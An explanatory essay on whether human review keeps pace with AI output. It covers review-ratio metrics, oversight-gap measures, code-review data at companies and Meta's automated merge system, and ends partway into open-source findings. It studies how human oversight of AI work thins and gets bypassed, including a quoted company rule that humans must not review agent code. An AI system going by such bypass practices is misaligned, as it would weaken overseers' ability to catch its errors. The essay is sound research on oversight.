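# Human review capacity and the volume of AI output: can people still check what AI systems do?

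## What is the ratio of human review to AI output, and how can it be measured?

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has written, proposed or done, and can refuse it or have it changed. Regulators rely heavily on such review. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to detect and deal with anomalies. Such rules depend on reviewers having enough time, which they may not have now that AI systems produce code, documents and decisions so quickly. One way to track the problem is to compare the hours people spend checking with the amount of output to be checked.

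The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November number, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that must review whatever the public sends them. Trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, which is plausible but unproven. To examine an application, an examiner must read the claims (which define what the applicant wants protected), compare them with earlier inventions and write a reasoned decision. Applicants in Japan request examination separately from filing, so this work does not all arrive at once. But no office can train twice as many examiners in a month. If most of these applicants request examination, either the queue will grow or each application will get less time.

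Software teams face the same pressure from AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a large language model inside software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act with the tools it has and observe the outcome. Agents that write code usually deliver it as a pull request, a proposed change to a body of code that someone is supposed to check before it is merged.

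What counts as a check varies. In a substantive review, the human leaves a written comment. A silent approval has no comment and may or may not follow a careful reading. Rubber-stamping is approval without any check that could have led to a refusal, and in a software project's records it looks the same as a silent approval. Oversight is a broader term. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses it for all the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system.

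Review is meant to support resilience, which is the ability of a system to absorb a disturbance and return to normal working. It is also meant to support correctability, the narrower ability of people to notice an AI system's mistake, trace it, stop it and undo its effects. Review mostly helps people notice mistakes. The amount of review a company does doesn't determine how quickly it can undo them. A company might read every pull request carefully and still have no quick way to reverse a bad one after release.

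### State variables and control parameters

In the study of systems that can tip from one condition into another, a state variable describes the system's condition, and a control parameter is an outside influence on it. The standard example is a lake, where the clarity of the water is a state variable and the phosphorus that washes in from nearby farmland is a control parameter.

The review ratio is the number of human hours spent checking divided by the amount of AI output in the same period. It describes part of the organisation's present condition and can drift for months without anyone deciding that it should. A low ratio suggests that mistakes are getting through. Output volume is often what changes first, and reviewers have little control over it.

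Neither fit is perfect, because volume is part of the ratio. If output doubles and review hours stay the same, the ratio halves before the organisation has responded. In a lake, by contrast, phosphorus can build up for a long time while the water stays clear. The ratio therefore behaves like a state variable only to the extent that review hours also change, because managers hire, reviewers work late, or people give up and skim. The share of errors that reviewers catch would be a better state variable, but it is much harder to measure, which makes the ratio an attractive stand-in.

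A patent office doesn't control how many applications it receives, because anyone may apply. Naito contrasts this with AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the hospital controls the caseload and reviewers may be able to keep up. A company that runs its own agents is closer to the hospital. Reid and colleagues advise such organisations to set a maximum review load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. A company that followed this advice would adjust the volume of AI output to its reviewers' workload.

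### Choosing what to count

The definition fits on one line:

review ratio = H / V

where H is human review effort in a period and V is the AI output of that period. Nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding what to put in for the two letters.

Hours are the natural unit for H, but few organisations record them. Headcount is easier to get, but it gives a tired novice the same weight as an expert. The number of completed reviews is the easiest to get, since software platforms log it automatically, but it is the worst of the three because a ten-second approval and a two-hour audit each count as one.

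V, the volume of AI output, can be measured in at least as many ways. Pull requests can get larger without becoming more numerous, so counting them can miss growth in output. Lines of code measure size, but a thousand lines of machine-generated test data may need less attention than one changed line in a password check. If V counts an agent's individual actions, one modest task can add hundreds of file edits and commands, most of them harmless. For systems that recommend loans or medical treatment, the decision is the obvious unit, but the stakes vary enormously from one decision to another.

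Patent applications again make the point concrete. One with three claims and a ten-page description, Naito observes, burdens an examiner far less than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. He proposes to weight each submission by a score built from things a clerk could count. Divide each count by the median for the field, replace any result below one with one, raise each to a chosen weight, and multiply:

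S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

With all weights set to one, an application at twice the median on three features scores 8. An application at ten times the median on one feature and a fifth of the median on two others scores 10. Without the floor at one, the second application would score only 0.4, because the two low values would offset the very high one. Nobody has validated such a composite score against actual review times in these fields, and Naito presents his as a proposal for institutions to test on their own records.

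A score like this measures effort rather than stakes. Weighting by stakes means deciding how many routine changes equal one change to a payment system, and there is no agreed way to do that. Whoever picks the weights therefore strongly influences the trend.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A team has 100 hours a week for review, both before and after it adopts coding agents. Before, it receives 200 pull requests a week, averaging 100 lines each. After, it receives 400, averaging 250 lines. High-stakes changes, each of which the team counts as ten ordinary ones, rise from 40 a week to 50. Every pull request gets exactly one review throughout.

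| Invented team, per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time per pull request | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | halves |
| Review time per 1,000 lines | 5 hours | 1 hour | falls to a fifth |
| Review time per stakes-weighted unit | 10.7 minutes | 7.1 minutes | falls by about a third |
| Reviews per pull request | 1 | 1 | none |

All four rows describe the same team in the same weeks. A manager who wanted to reassure the board would choose the last one.

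H/V has no threshold that marks when review time becomes inadequate. In the invented example, fifteen minutes per pull request may be plenty or far too little, depending on how long a proper check takes. Naito adds that time to the calculation. He writes V for the number of outputs, L for the reviewer time that one output needs at the required depth, and C for the reviewer time available. Reviewers can check everything carefully only if V × L ≤ C, so the ratio to watch is C/(V × L), which must be at least 1. Suppose that a proper check takes 15 minutes per 100 lines. The invented team needed 50 hours of review a week before the agents arrived and had 100, a ratio of 2. Afterwards it needs 250 hours and still has 100, a ratio of 0.4. The pull-request count alone would not show when the ratio fell below 1.

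The number and length of outputs do not determine L. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison from READY, work on the cost of oversight. Two AI systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points when they worked alone, but to reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Two organisations with equal volume and equally accurate systems could therefore need different amounts of checking, and the same review ratio could be adequate in one and too low in the other.

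Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to any measure of this type in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, warning that any ratio between humans and AI is likely to be inflated from now on. They point to a mathematical result for which OpenAI's agents generated 130 billion tokens (fragments of text), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Measured in tokens, the review ratio for that project is almost zero. But a computer had verified the final proof, so no one needed to read all that text to trust it. The objection is strong against using raw text as the denominator, but much weaker when V counts only outputs that take effect in the world and that no mechanical check can settle, which is roughly how Naito limits his own analysis.

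### Capacity, coverage and depth

A single ratio combines quantities that can change independently. Review capacity is how much output the available reviewers can check properly in a given time. Review coverage is the share of outputs that at least one human has reviewed. Review depth is how thorough each review is.

The depth of review can fall while coverage stays the same, and there is good evidence of this from before the AI boom. When patent examiners in the United States are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. They still examine every application, so a coverage statistic would stay at 100%. But economists who followed individual examiners found, as Naito recounts, that examiners then searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less valid on average.

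Coverage, the share of AI actions that people review, can fall without reducing depth, the care given to each review. Reid and colleagues recommend letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and reserving human attention for those that are irreversible, novel or high in impact. People then see a much smaller share of actions but may review those more carefully than before. Whether this is a loss depends on how well the actions are sorted, since no person will review a dangerous action that has been classified as low-risk.

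Finally, capacity can change without visibly affecting the other two, as long as there is slack. Before agents were introduced, the invented team had twice the review hours it needed. It could have lost a quarter of its reviewers without skipping or skimming anything, and would have noticed the effect only when volume rose.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a more worrying version. They argue that long use of AI systems wears down the skills that checking requires, so a reviewer with the same job title and hours becomes a worse reviewer over time. Developers who spend less time writing code become less familiar with the code they must judge. They start to treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or passing tests as proof that the code is right. If this is correct, H overstates real capacity by a margin that widens every year. The argument draws on decades of solid automation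 research and on recent studies of AI users, some of which are small or rely on self-reports. It is a reason to distrust a stable H, but it doesn't establish how quickly to discount it.

Depth is the hardest of these to observe. Time per review is a rough guide, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing it with the time a competent reviewer needs. It also pairs the rate at which reviewers overrule the machine with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrules a system known to make errors is not really reviewing. The most direct method is the planted-error test, which inserts a known fault or a dangerous request to see whether reviewers catch it. US airport security already does this by adding fictitious weapons to screeners' live X-ray images. Pistillo and colleagues note that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because people behave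 differently when they suspect a test.

### The gap between needed and achieved oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) is the fullest attempt to organize these quantities, and it focuses on AI companies. It proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI systems are taking over AI research and development, and with what effects. Under its definition, oversight requires an actor to understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI output for errors.

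Their framework defines four terms. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, and is broader than review capacity because it includes expertise and monitoring tools as well as human labour. Oversight achieved is how much oversight actually happens. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved. The gap is not calculated from capacity because organisations can leave capacity unused, through negligence or to save money.

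Chan and colleagues see several ways in which automation could narrow the gap:

- Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on checking.
- AI systems leave logs and written reasoning behind them, which makes their work easier to audit than a human colleague's.
- Continuous monitoring, which few employees would tolerate, is feasible for agents.
- Better automated checking tools could arrive sooner.
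- More capable systems could simply make fewer mistakes, which lowers demand.

There are more ways for the gap to widen than to narrow. On the supply side, AI-produced research might become too strange for people to follow, and its errors too subtle to spot. Companies might employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to check the work. Those who remain could lose the detailed knowledge of the code that helps them spot errors, and fast progress could push them into hasty decisions. On the demand side, AI systems might make more errors than people, individual decisions might carry higher stakes, and automated researchers can produce far more experiments, code and decisions to review per hour.

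These arguments are all about what could happen, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data. They also concede in a footnote that the first hopeful point is weaker than it looks, because researchers may use their freed-up time to make the next model more capable.

The review ratio captures only part of the framework. A smaller staff would lower H and faster agents would raise V, so the ratio would fall in either case. It would not change if results became stranger, errors became subtler, people lost expertise or the stakes rose. It also would not improve if AI systems became more reliable, even though less checking might be needed. The ratio could therefore halve while the gap narrows, or hold steady while the gap widens.

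One weakness of the gap is that demand depends on how one trades safety against speed and cost, and people differ on that. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in demand rather than its absolute level, so one can sometimes tell whether the gap is growing, but not how large it is. H/V is cruder, but someone could calculate it now.

### Metrics that bear on review

Four of the fourteen metrics deal with human checking directly.

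Researcher time allocation is the closest thing to a measurement of H. Software on researchers' computers would sort their activities into categories, including reviewing AI-generated outputs, and the company would report the median and mean share of time spent on each. Shares alone don't show total review hours, which stay the same if the share of time spent on review doubles while the number of researchers halves. The software also would not capture mental effort or thinking done away from the screen, and staff may object to the surveillance.

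A second metric, the oversight effectiveness retrospective, measures results. A company takes a random sample of AI-generated outputs, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments or monitoring logs from a training run. For each output, it records whether and how a human reviewed it, whether AI helped with the review, what defects were found, how severe they were and when they were found. More defects at the same level of oversight would mean that demand for oversight is rising, while more defects overall would point to a widening gap. This is the only one of the four metrics that tracks the gap itself, but Chan and colleagues also rate it as the most work for companies. People disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in a scientific analysis, many outputs are part human and part machine, and companies may differ in how thorough a check they count as a review.

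A more serious problem is that nobody can count the defects that haven't been found. Naito expresses this algebraically. If each of V outputs contains an error with probability p, and reviewers detect an error with probability d, they find V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). In an invented example with 1,000 outputs, an error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, reviewers find 40 errors and miss 10. If volume doubles and detection falls to 40%, they still find 40 errors but miss 60. Retrospectives are useful to the extent that they dig deeper than the original review, and random sampling helps with that, but a second review by the same overstretched people would repeat the failures of the first.

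Chan and colleagues also propose a survey on AI use in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide computing power between teams, or whether to release a model. For each decision, the people involved would report whether an AI system had drafted the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation they adopted without significant changes, and what oversight they had exercised. Unlike the hours-per-pull-request figure, the survey starts from the decisions that matter most. However, the answers would be subjective, and researchers may prefer not to admit how much of a decision they left to a machine.

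AI permission lists, the last of the four, record which actions AI systems may take and what human approval, if any, each one needs. Companies have to settle these permissions anyway, so writing them down takes little extra work. A list that grows more permissive month by month is a clear sign that people are leaving more to AI. But actual practice may be looser than the list, since managers may grant exceptions freely and the required approval may be a formality.

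Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with the survey, the time tracking and the permission lists, because these are the most feasible. This is sensible advice, but these metrics cover effort, involvement and policy. A company could report all of them without learning whether its reviewers catch problems.

### Has anyone published the ratio as a measure of resilience?

No one appears to have published the ratio of human review to AI output (H/V) as a measure of an organisation's resilience, although the fields involved use such different vocabularies that an equivalent may exist under another name. The nearest published form is Naito's C/(V × L), which he treats as a condition that institutions must meet for their review to be real, and which he calls an uncalibrated hypothesis. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load per reviewer, in effect the inverse ratio, as a working limit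 for managers. Chan and colleagues include demand, capacity and achievement but do not divide one by another. The idea that a falling H/V shows an organisation losing its resilience combines these parts, and no one appears to have tested the combination.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of resilience because it describes an ordinary week, whereas resilience is about what happens after a shock. Pistillo and colleagues propose a measure that comes closer to the usual meaning of resilience. They would add up three delays: from an agent's action to the moment an automated monitor flags it, from the flag to a human's review, and from the review to a fix. This total recovery time would lengthen when a burst of flags overwhelmed the reviewers, even if the average ratio for the month looked healthy.

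## What has happened to code review in companies that write code with AI?

Software companies keep good records of code review. Every pull request lists its author and reviewers, their comments and the time of each step, so researchers can compare review before and after AI tools arrived. The records don't include the hours people spent, so nobody can calculate the review ratio directly from them. But they show how many people reviewed, how much there was to review, and which changes no human looked at.

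*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account, though it covers only one company, a mid-sized business software firm with several hundred engineers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm paid for commercial AI coding tools and put no limit on their use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company gave the researchers its pull-request history and its logs of who had used AI tools, but took no part in the analysis. Excluding bots, the data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

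### How much of the extra code came from AI?

The engineers roughly met the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code, up from almost none before the order.

Output might have doubled for reasons other than AI. People under pressure to produce more pull requests can work longer hours or split one change into three. To isolate the part due to AI, He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI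 is roughly the remaining 20 percentage points. The design is "staggered" because developers started using AI at different times, some well before the order and others months after it, which helps to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the order.

The design assumes that, without AI, the output of developers who took it up would have followed the same trend as that of other developers. Their output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption. However, if developers tended to start working harder in the same month they started using AI, the estimated effect of AI would wrongly include the effect of that extra work.

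By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept climbing with use, to about 1.5 times the old level by April 2026. The size of the gain is uncertain, with estimates of the average effect after adoption ranging from 14% to 42% depending on the estimator. The two lowest estimates are not statistically significant at the 5% level. There is good evidence that developers did not inflate the figures by splitting their changes into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

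The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, while the number per developer doubled. This implies that about 1.5 times as many people were writing code, so reviewers were dealing with a growing workforce as well as with AI.

### Three times the pull requests, half as many reviewers again

The number of reviewers also rose about 1.5 times, which left each with about twice as many pull requests as before. One would expect this in a company where developers review one another's work and each starts to produce twice as much. Hiring more developers adds reviewers, but it adds authors at the same rate.

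The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. The AI share overtook the human share soon after the June 2025 order. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, but silent approvals stayed at around half.

The causal design doesn't cover these figures, which are a single series from one company that He and colleagues describe without estimating what drove it. The company's own decisions clearly played a part, since late in the period it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

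Percentages also don't show the growth in volume. Calculating the change in the number of reviews means multiplying each share by the volume, and the starting figures for both must come from the same period. He and colleagues measure the 3.1-fold growth from January to April 2025 but give no date for the starting shares. In the table, these shares are assumed to describe those same months.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
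|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| A human left a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| A human reviewed without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

The number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold, while the number with substantive review rose by about two thirds. The ninefold figure is sensitive to the original review coverage because it starts from a small number. The increase would have been about eightfold if coverage had started at 88%, or tenfold if it had started at 90%. The two-thirds figure depends on the starting month. Substantive review peaked at about 48% of merged pull requests before the order, and if the table used 48% instead of 39%, the number of pull requests with substantive review would have grown by only about a third.

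A separate count suggests the table is roughly right. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. Dividing the table's growth figures by the 1.5-fold growth in the number of reviewers gives 1.1 times as many pull requests with comments per reviewer and 1.9 times as many without.

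People at this company therefore kept reviewing. They commented on more pull requests than before, at about the same rate per person, but nearly all the additional output got either an approval without comments or no human review. If each reviewer spent the same number of hours as before, review time per pull request roughly halved, and review time per line fell further because the pull requests had also grown.

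AI reviewed many of the pull requests that humans did not. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests and AI reviewed 84%, so at most 16% had no review and at least 52% had both kinds. How much protection this gives depends on the quality of the AI reviews. According to *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), AI reviewers tend to comment too much on style and too little on correctness and security.

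Reviewers did not seem to treat AI-written code more casually than other code. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review as those without it. After the order, they also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge. This is evidence against the idea that people trust AI code and approve it with little checking. Review seems to have decreased for everyone's code at once. But the company assigned the labels, and by the end few pull requests lacked one, which left little to compare against.

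### How the backlog cleared

Waiting times followed a similar pattern. One measure of the queue is the time within which nine out of ten merged pull requests go from first commit to merge. At this company, that time rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. A manager watching it would have concluded that the reviewers had caught up.

For pull requests that received a substantive review, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because a smaller share of pull requests received a substantive review, and the rest moved quickly.

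This is a real example of the problem illustrated by the invented team in the previous section. The company met its target for merged pull requests. The overall waiting time for nine out of ten merged pull requests first got worse and then recovered. Nobody could have learned from either measure that the share of changes with a human comment had almost halved. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review coverage and depth as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes may be merged without a human reading them.

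### Did the code get worse?

If human review catches many faults, removing so much of it should do some damage. He and his colleagues looked for damage in three places and found no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

- **Merges.** The share of pull requests that the company merged went from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat.
- **Reverts.** A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. Each developer made about 1.4 times as many of them, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.
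- **Follow-up fixes.** After merging an AI-written pull request, authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, by 5.3 percentage points. But they were also more likely to open a new feature there, by 4.8 points. They seem to have been busier in general, and the extra fixes were not statistically distinguishable from the extra features.

The merge rate is the weakest of these measures because it depends partly on review, and a company that checks less will reject less. The small decline here is, if anything, a mildly good sign, since it suggests that people or AI reviewers were still rejecting some work.

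Reverts are better evidence, but somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and fewer people were now reading the code. He and colleagues also point out that the share of changes that are reverted becomes less informative as volume grows, because many small harmless changes would push it down even if the dangerous ones were as bad as ever. AI may also have made developers less inclined to undo a faulty change, since an agent can write a patch in minutes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer did grow 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general. Some of these may have repaired old faults that nobody previously had time for, and others may have repaired new faults in AI-written code, but the researchers had no issue-tracker data to tell them apart.

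The follow-up test compares AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month. Since human review had thinned for both kinds, any harm from thinner review would show up in both and cancel out. The test can therefore suggest that AI-written code is no more faulty than the rest, but not whether the company lost anything by reviewing less. It also misses fixes by a colleague, fixes in another repository and any problem that takes longer than two weeks to surface.

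These results rule out a collapse, but not slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain or security holes that nobody has found yet. A company could learn more from the retrospectives Chan and colleagues propose, especially if it compared human-reviewed changes with similar ones that no human had seen.

### Meta's attempt to automate review

Developers at Meta, a much larger company, are also producing more code to review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that over one year the number of diffs (Meta's term for pull requests) per developer rose by 51%, and the average diff that a person merged grew by about 106% in lines of significant code. Together, these increases imply about three times as much code per developer, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same diffs. Adams and colleagues, who work at Meta,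 attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents.

The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours declined, by an unreported amount, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review. The size of the diffs probably matters as much as their number. Reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in large changes, according to research surveyed in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), and the usual advice is to read no more than 200 lines an hour.

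Meta's response was a system called RADAR, which picks out diffs that can go in without a human reading them first. Some purely mechanical edits, such as renaming a function everywhere it occurs, skip individual checks because engineers have already approved the tool that makes them. A diff from an AI agent must pass three tests:

1. Fixed rules exclude certain code altogether, including open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law. They also exclude any type of agent task that has caused a production incident in the past 60 days.
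2. A machine-learning model predicts how likely the diff is to cause an incident. Only diffs below a chosen percentile of risk continue.
3. A language model reads the change. It must classify every part as a safe type, such as deleting unused code or adding a test, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

A diff that passes every test is merged after a set waiting period, during which a human can still reject it. A diff that fails any test goes to a human reviewer.

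Meta's risk limits are stricter for people than for AI agents. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written diffs qualify. For agents, the cut-off is the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the agent is doing a type of task with a good record. The looser limits for agents make sense because their tasks are narrow and repetitive and Meta can track how each type turns out, whereas a human author could submit any kind of change.

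RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and merged more than 331,000 of them, reaching 25,000 reviews a day. The diffs it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other diffs and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These differences mostly reflect selection, because RADAR accepts only diffs that a model has already scored as unlikely to cause an incident. Their incident rate should be low whoever reviews them. To learn what human review would have added, Meta would need to compare diffs with the same risk score, some reviewed by people and some not. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign diffs at random. Experts at the company also examined the incidents by hand and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the footnote reporting this is terse.

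Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a diff fell by "over 330%", which can't be right, since a time can't fall by more than 100%. Presumably they mean that diffs reviewed by humans took several times as long to close. The more relevant figure is the time diffs spent in review, which was 35% lower.

Meta has since loosened the system by moving the main risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, which doubled the range of diffs that could qualify. It saw no rise in reverts or incidents. Adams and colleagues conclude that a company can start with a cautious threshold and relax it as confidence grows. Each step may be reasonable, but a company that relaxes the threshold whenever incidents stay rare will stop only when they become more common, after it has already passed the safe limit. Faults that take years to cause problems would not slow it down.

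RADAR was supposed to free people to look harder at risky changes, but it is unknown whether it has. Adams and colleagues don't report whether the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours recovered, and they leave the effect on backlogs to future research. At He and colleagues' company, the queue for careful review stayed slow even after the company began letting other changes skip it.

### What reviewers say

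In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers why people stop leaving comments, which software logs can't show. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then ran a survey from July 29 to August 21, 2026 that drew 2,590 usable responses. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft and the other was an intern there, although they describe the company they studied only as a large multinational that makes software.

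Of the 322 reviewers who answered the relevant questions, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More than half said they now put more effort into checking whether a pull request solves the right problem.

This change could be good or bad. In some interviews, developers said that AI tools now fix the small mistakes and leave them free to think about design. Others described a heavier load and shallower reviews. Both groups would say that their attention had moved to higher-level concerns, so we can't tell from the 71% how many reviewers can trust the details and how many have no time to check them.

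Besides the volume, reviewers complained that authors took too little responsibility for code an AI had written, and that companies pressed everyone to go faster. An author who writes a change by hand has read it at least once. If the author hasn't properly read an agent's work, the reviewer may be the first person to do so and will need longer, so in Naito's terms L rises along with V.

Half the respondents said that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. Adams and colleagues raise a related worry about Meta, where review has traditionally spread knowledge of the code among engineers. They think the trade-off is favourable for now, because RADAR handles diffs unlike those people usually review, but that it might change as automation spreads. This matters for future review capacity because people who learn less from reviews now may be less able to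 review code later.

The most surprising result concerns AI review. People who used AI to help them review did not report less difficulty in keeping up with the number of pull requests. Yet developers also said that AI made their reviews better and faster. There are at least three ways to reconcile these:

- Developers who are already swamped may be the most likely to turn to AI, which would hide any benefit.
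- The time saved may go straight into reviewing more pull requests.
- AI comments take time to read, and someone has to decide which of them are right.

A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations. The result makes it seem less likely that a company can solve the problem just by giving reviewers an AI assistant, but it doesn't show that such assistants are useless.

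The respondents may also not have been typical. Newman and colleagues emailed 28,130 people who had commented on the company's development platform in the previous six weeks, and about 9% responded. Anyone who had approved pull requests during that time but never commented was left out. Silent approvals were the fastest-growing type of human review at the company He and colleagues studied, so the survey may have missed some of the reviewers whose answers mattered most.

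Unlike the other studies, the survey estimates the hours spent on review. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week, or about 26 to 43 hours a month. That can be compared with the volume of code at He and colleagues' company, assuming that each developer there reviews as much code as they write and follows the advice to read at most 200 lines an hour. The average developer changed about 5,200 lines a month in early 2025, which would take 26 hours to review. By April 2026 the figure was about 12,500 lines, or 63 hours. The review time reported in the survey would just cover the earlier volume but not the later one. The calculation combines data from two companies and treats every changed line alike, although many are tests or generated files that nobody needs to read closely. Even so, it suggests that reading everything carefully would now take more than a third of a developer's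 working month.

Reviewers said that two approaches helped most. One was for the company to support review, for example by writing down the unwritten knowledge about its code so that AI tools could use it. The other was to shift work from reviewers back to authors, for example by requiring a round of AI review before they submit anything. Both would reduce the time a human spends on each pull request. A few companies have instead removed people from review altogether. StrongDM, a software company quoted by Newman and colleagues, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

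### Is review really the bottleneck?

One simple explanation for these findings is that AI speeds up the writing of code, human reviewers can't keep pace, and unreviewed work piles up. If so, companies should see much more code but not much more finished software.

In 2025, Faros AI examined more than 10,000 developers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that it found teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests, but their review times were 91% longer. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about hidden delays. The results also compare different teams, and those that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways.

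In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang show that the gains from AI shrink between the writing of code and the release of software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Roughly, if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI, companies would raise their ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. AI output is therefore worth much less without people to handle it. But Demirer and colleagues infer the human bottleneck from the gap between stages, and "human effort" includes launching a product as well as reviewing code. They also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. Slow review can't explain why usage didn't rise, because the new apps had already been released.

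Other evidence fits less well. Jellyfish, another seller of engineering analytics, gave data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies to two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton. According to Jellyfish's summary of an early version of their paper, coding got faster and quality did not appear to suffer, but companies did not ship significantly more features. That looks like a bottleneck, but Jellyfish also says that pull requests are moving through the pipeline faster, whereas a growing review queue would slow them down. It suggests that the delay may lie elsewhere, in deciding what to build, testing it or coordinating between teams. It also suggests, without giving figures, that engineers may be spending some of the time they save on more thorough reviews. That would require engineers to have time to spare, and in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*,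 Chen and Stratton answer "maybe not".

Review slows output only as long as people insist on it. At the company He and colleagues studied, total output tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the company merged most of that output. This could not have happened if review were a hard limit. A reviewer with time to read ten pull requests properly can still approve twenty, and a company can merge another ten with no reviewer at all.

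Speed is therefore a poor guide to how well review is working. Faster pull requests could mean that reviewers have become more efficient or that they are checking less. At He and colleagues' company, waiting times first rose as the queue grew, then fell as more changes bypassed it. Faros collected its data in 2025, possibly while waiting times at other companies were still rising. Jellyfish's shrinking times could come from companies where many changes already bypassed the queue, or from companies that never had a review problem. We can't tell which, because Jellyfish's summary gives neither the share of pull requests that a human reviewed nor the share that drew a comment.

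## How have volunteer software projects coped with AI-written contributions?

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use and change, and most let strangers propose changes to the original. The maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, are often unpaid, and a project may have only one or two. These projects are a harder test of whether human review can keep up with AI output than the companies in the previous section, which can tell their engineers to slow down or hire more reviewers. Maintainers have no authority over the people who send them work, and usually no money to hire anyone.

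### Where the 61% figure comes from

Some people cite a figure of 61% for the share of AI agents' pull requests that get no human review. The source is a peer-reviewed conference paper, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), but its finding is slightly different. The paper studies 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. They come from repositories that at least 100 users have starred, a rough sign of popularity. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which uses the same set, reports that it covers 2,807 repositories and five agents, and that OpenAI's Codex produced about 65% of the pull requests.

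Duma and colleagues found that 61% had no recorded review by people or AI, and another 23% were reviewed only by AI. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't separate silent approvals from neglect, so people may have read some of them. The 16% figure, in contrast, may overstate human review. More than a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, and the comments counted as human review include "thanks".

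### Did maintainers merge the unreviewed work?

The significance of an unreviewed pull request depends on whether it was merged, closed or left open. If someone merged it, the project may now contain unread code. If someone closed it, the maintainers may have saved themselves the trouble of reading it. If it is still open, it is waiting for review.

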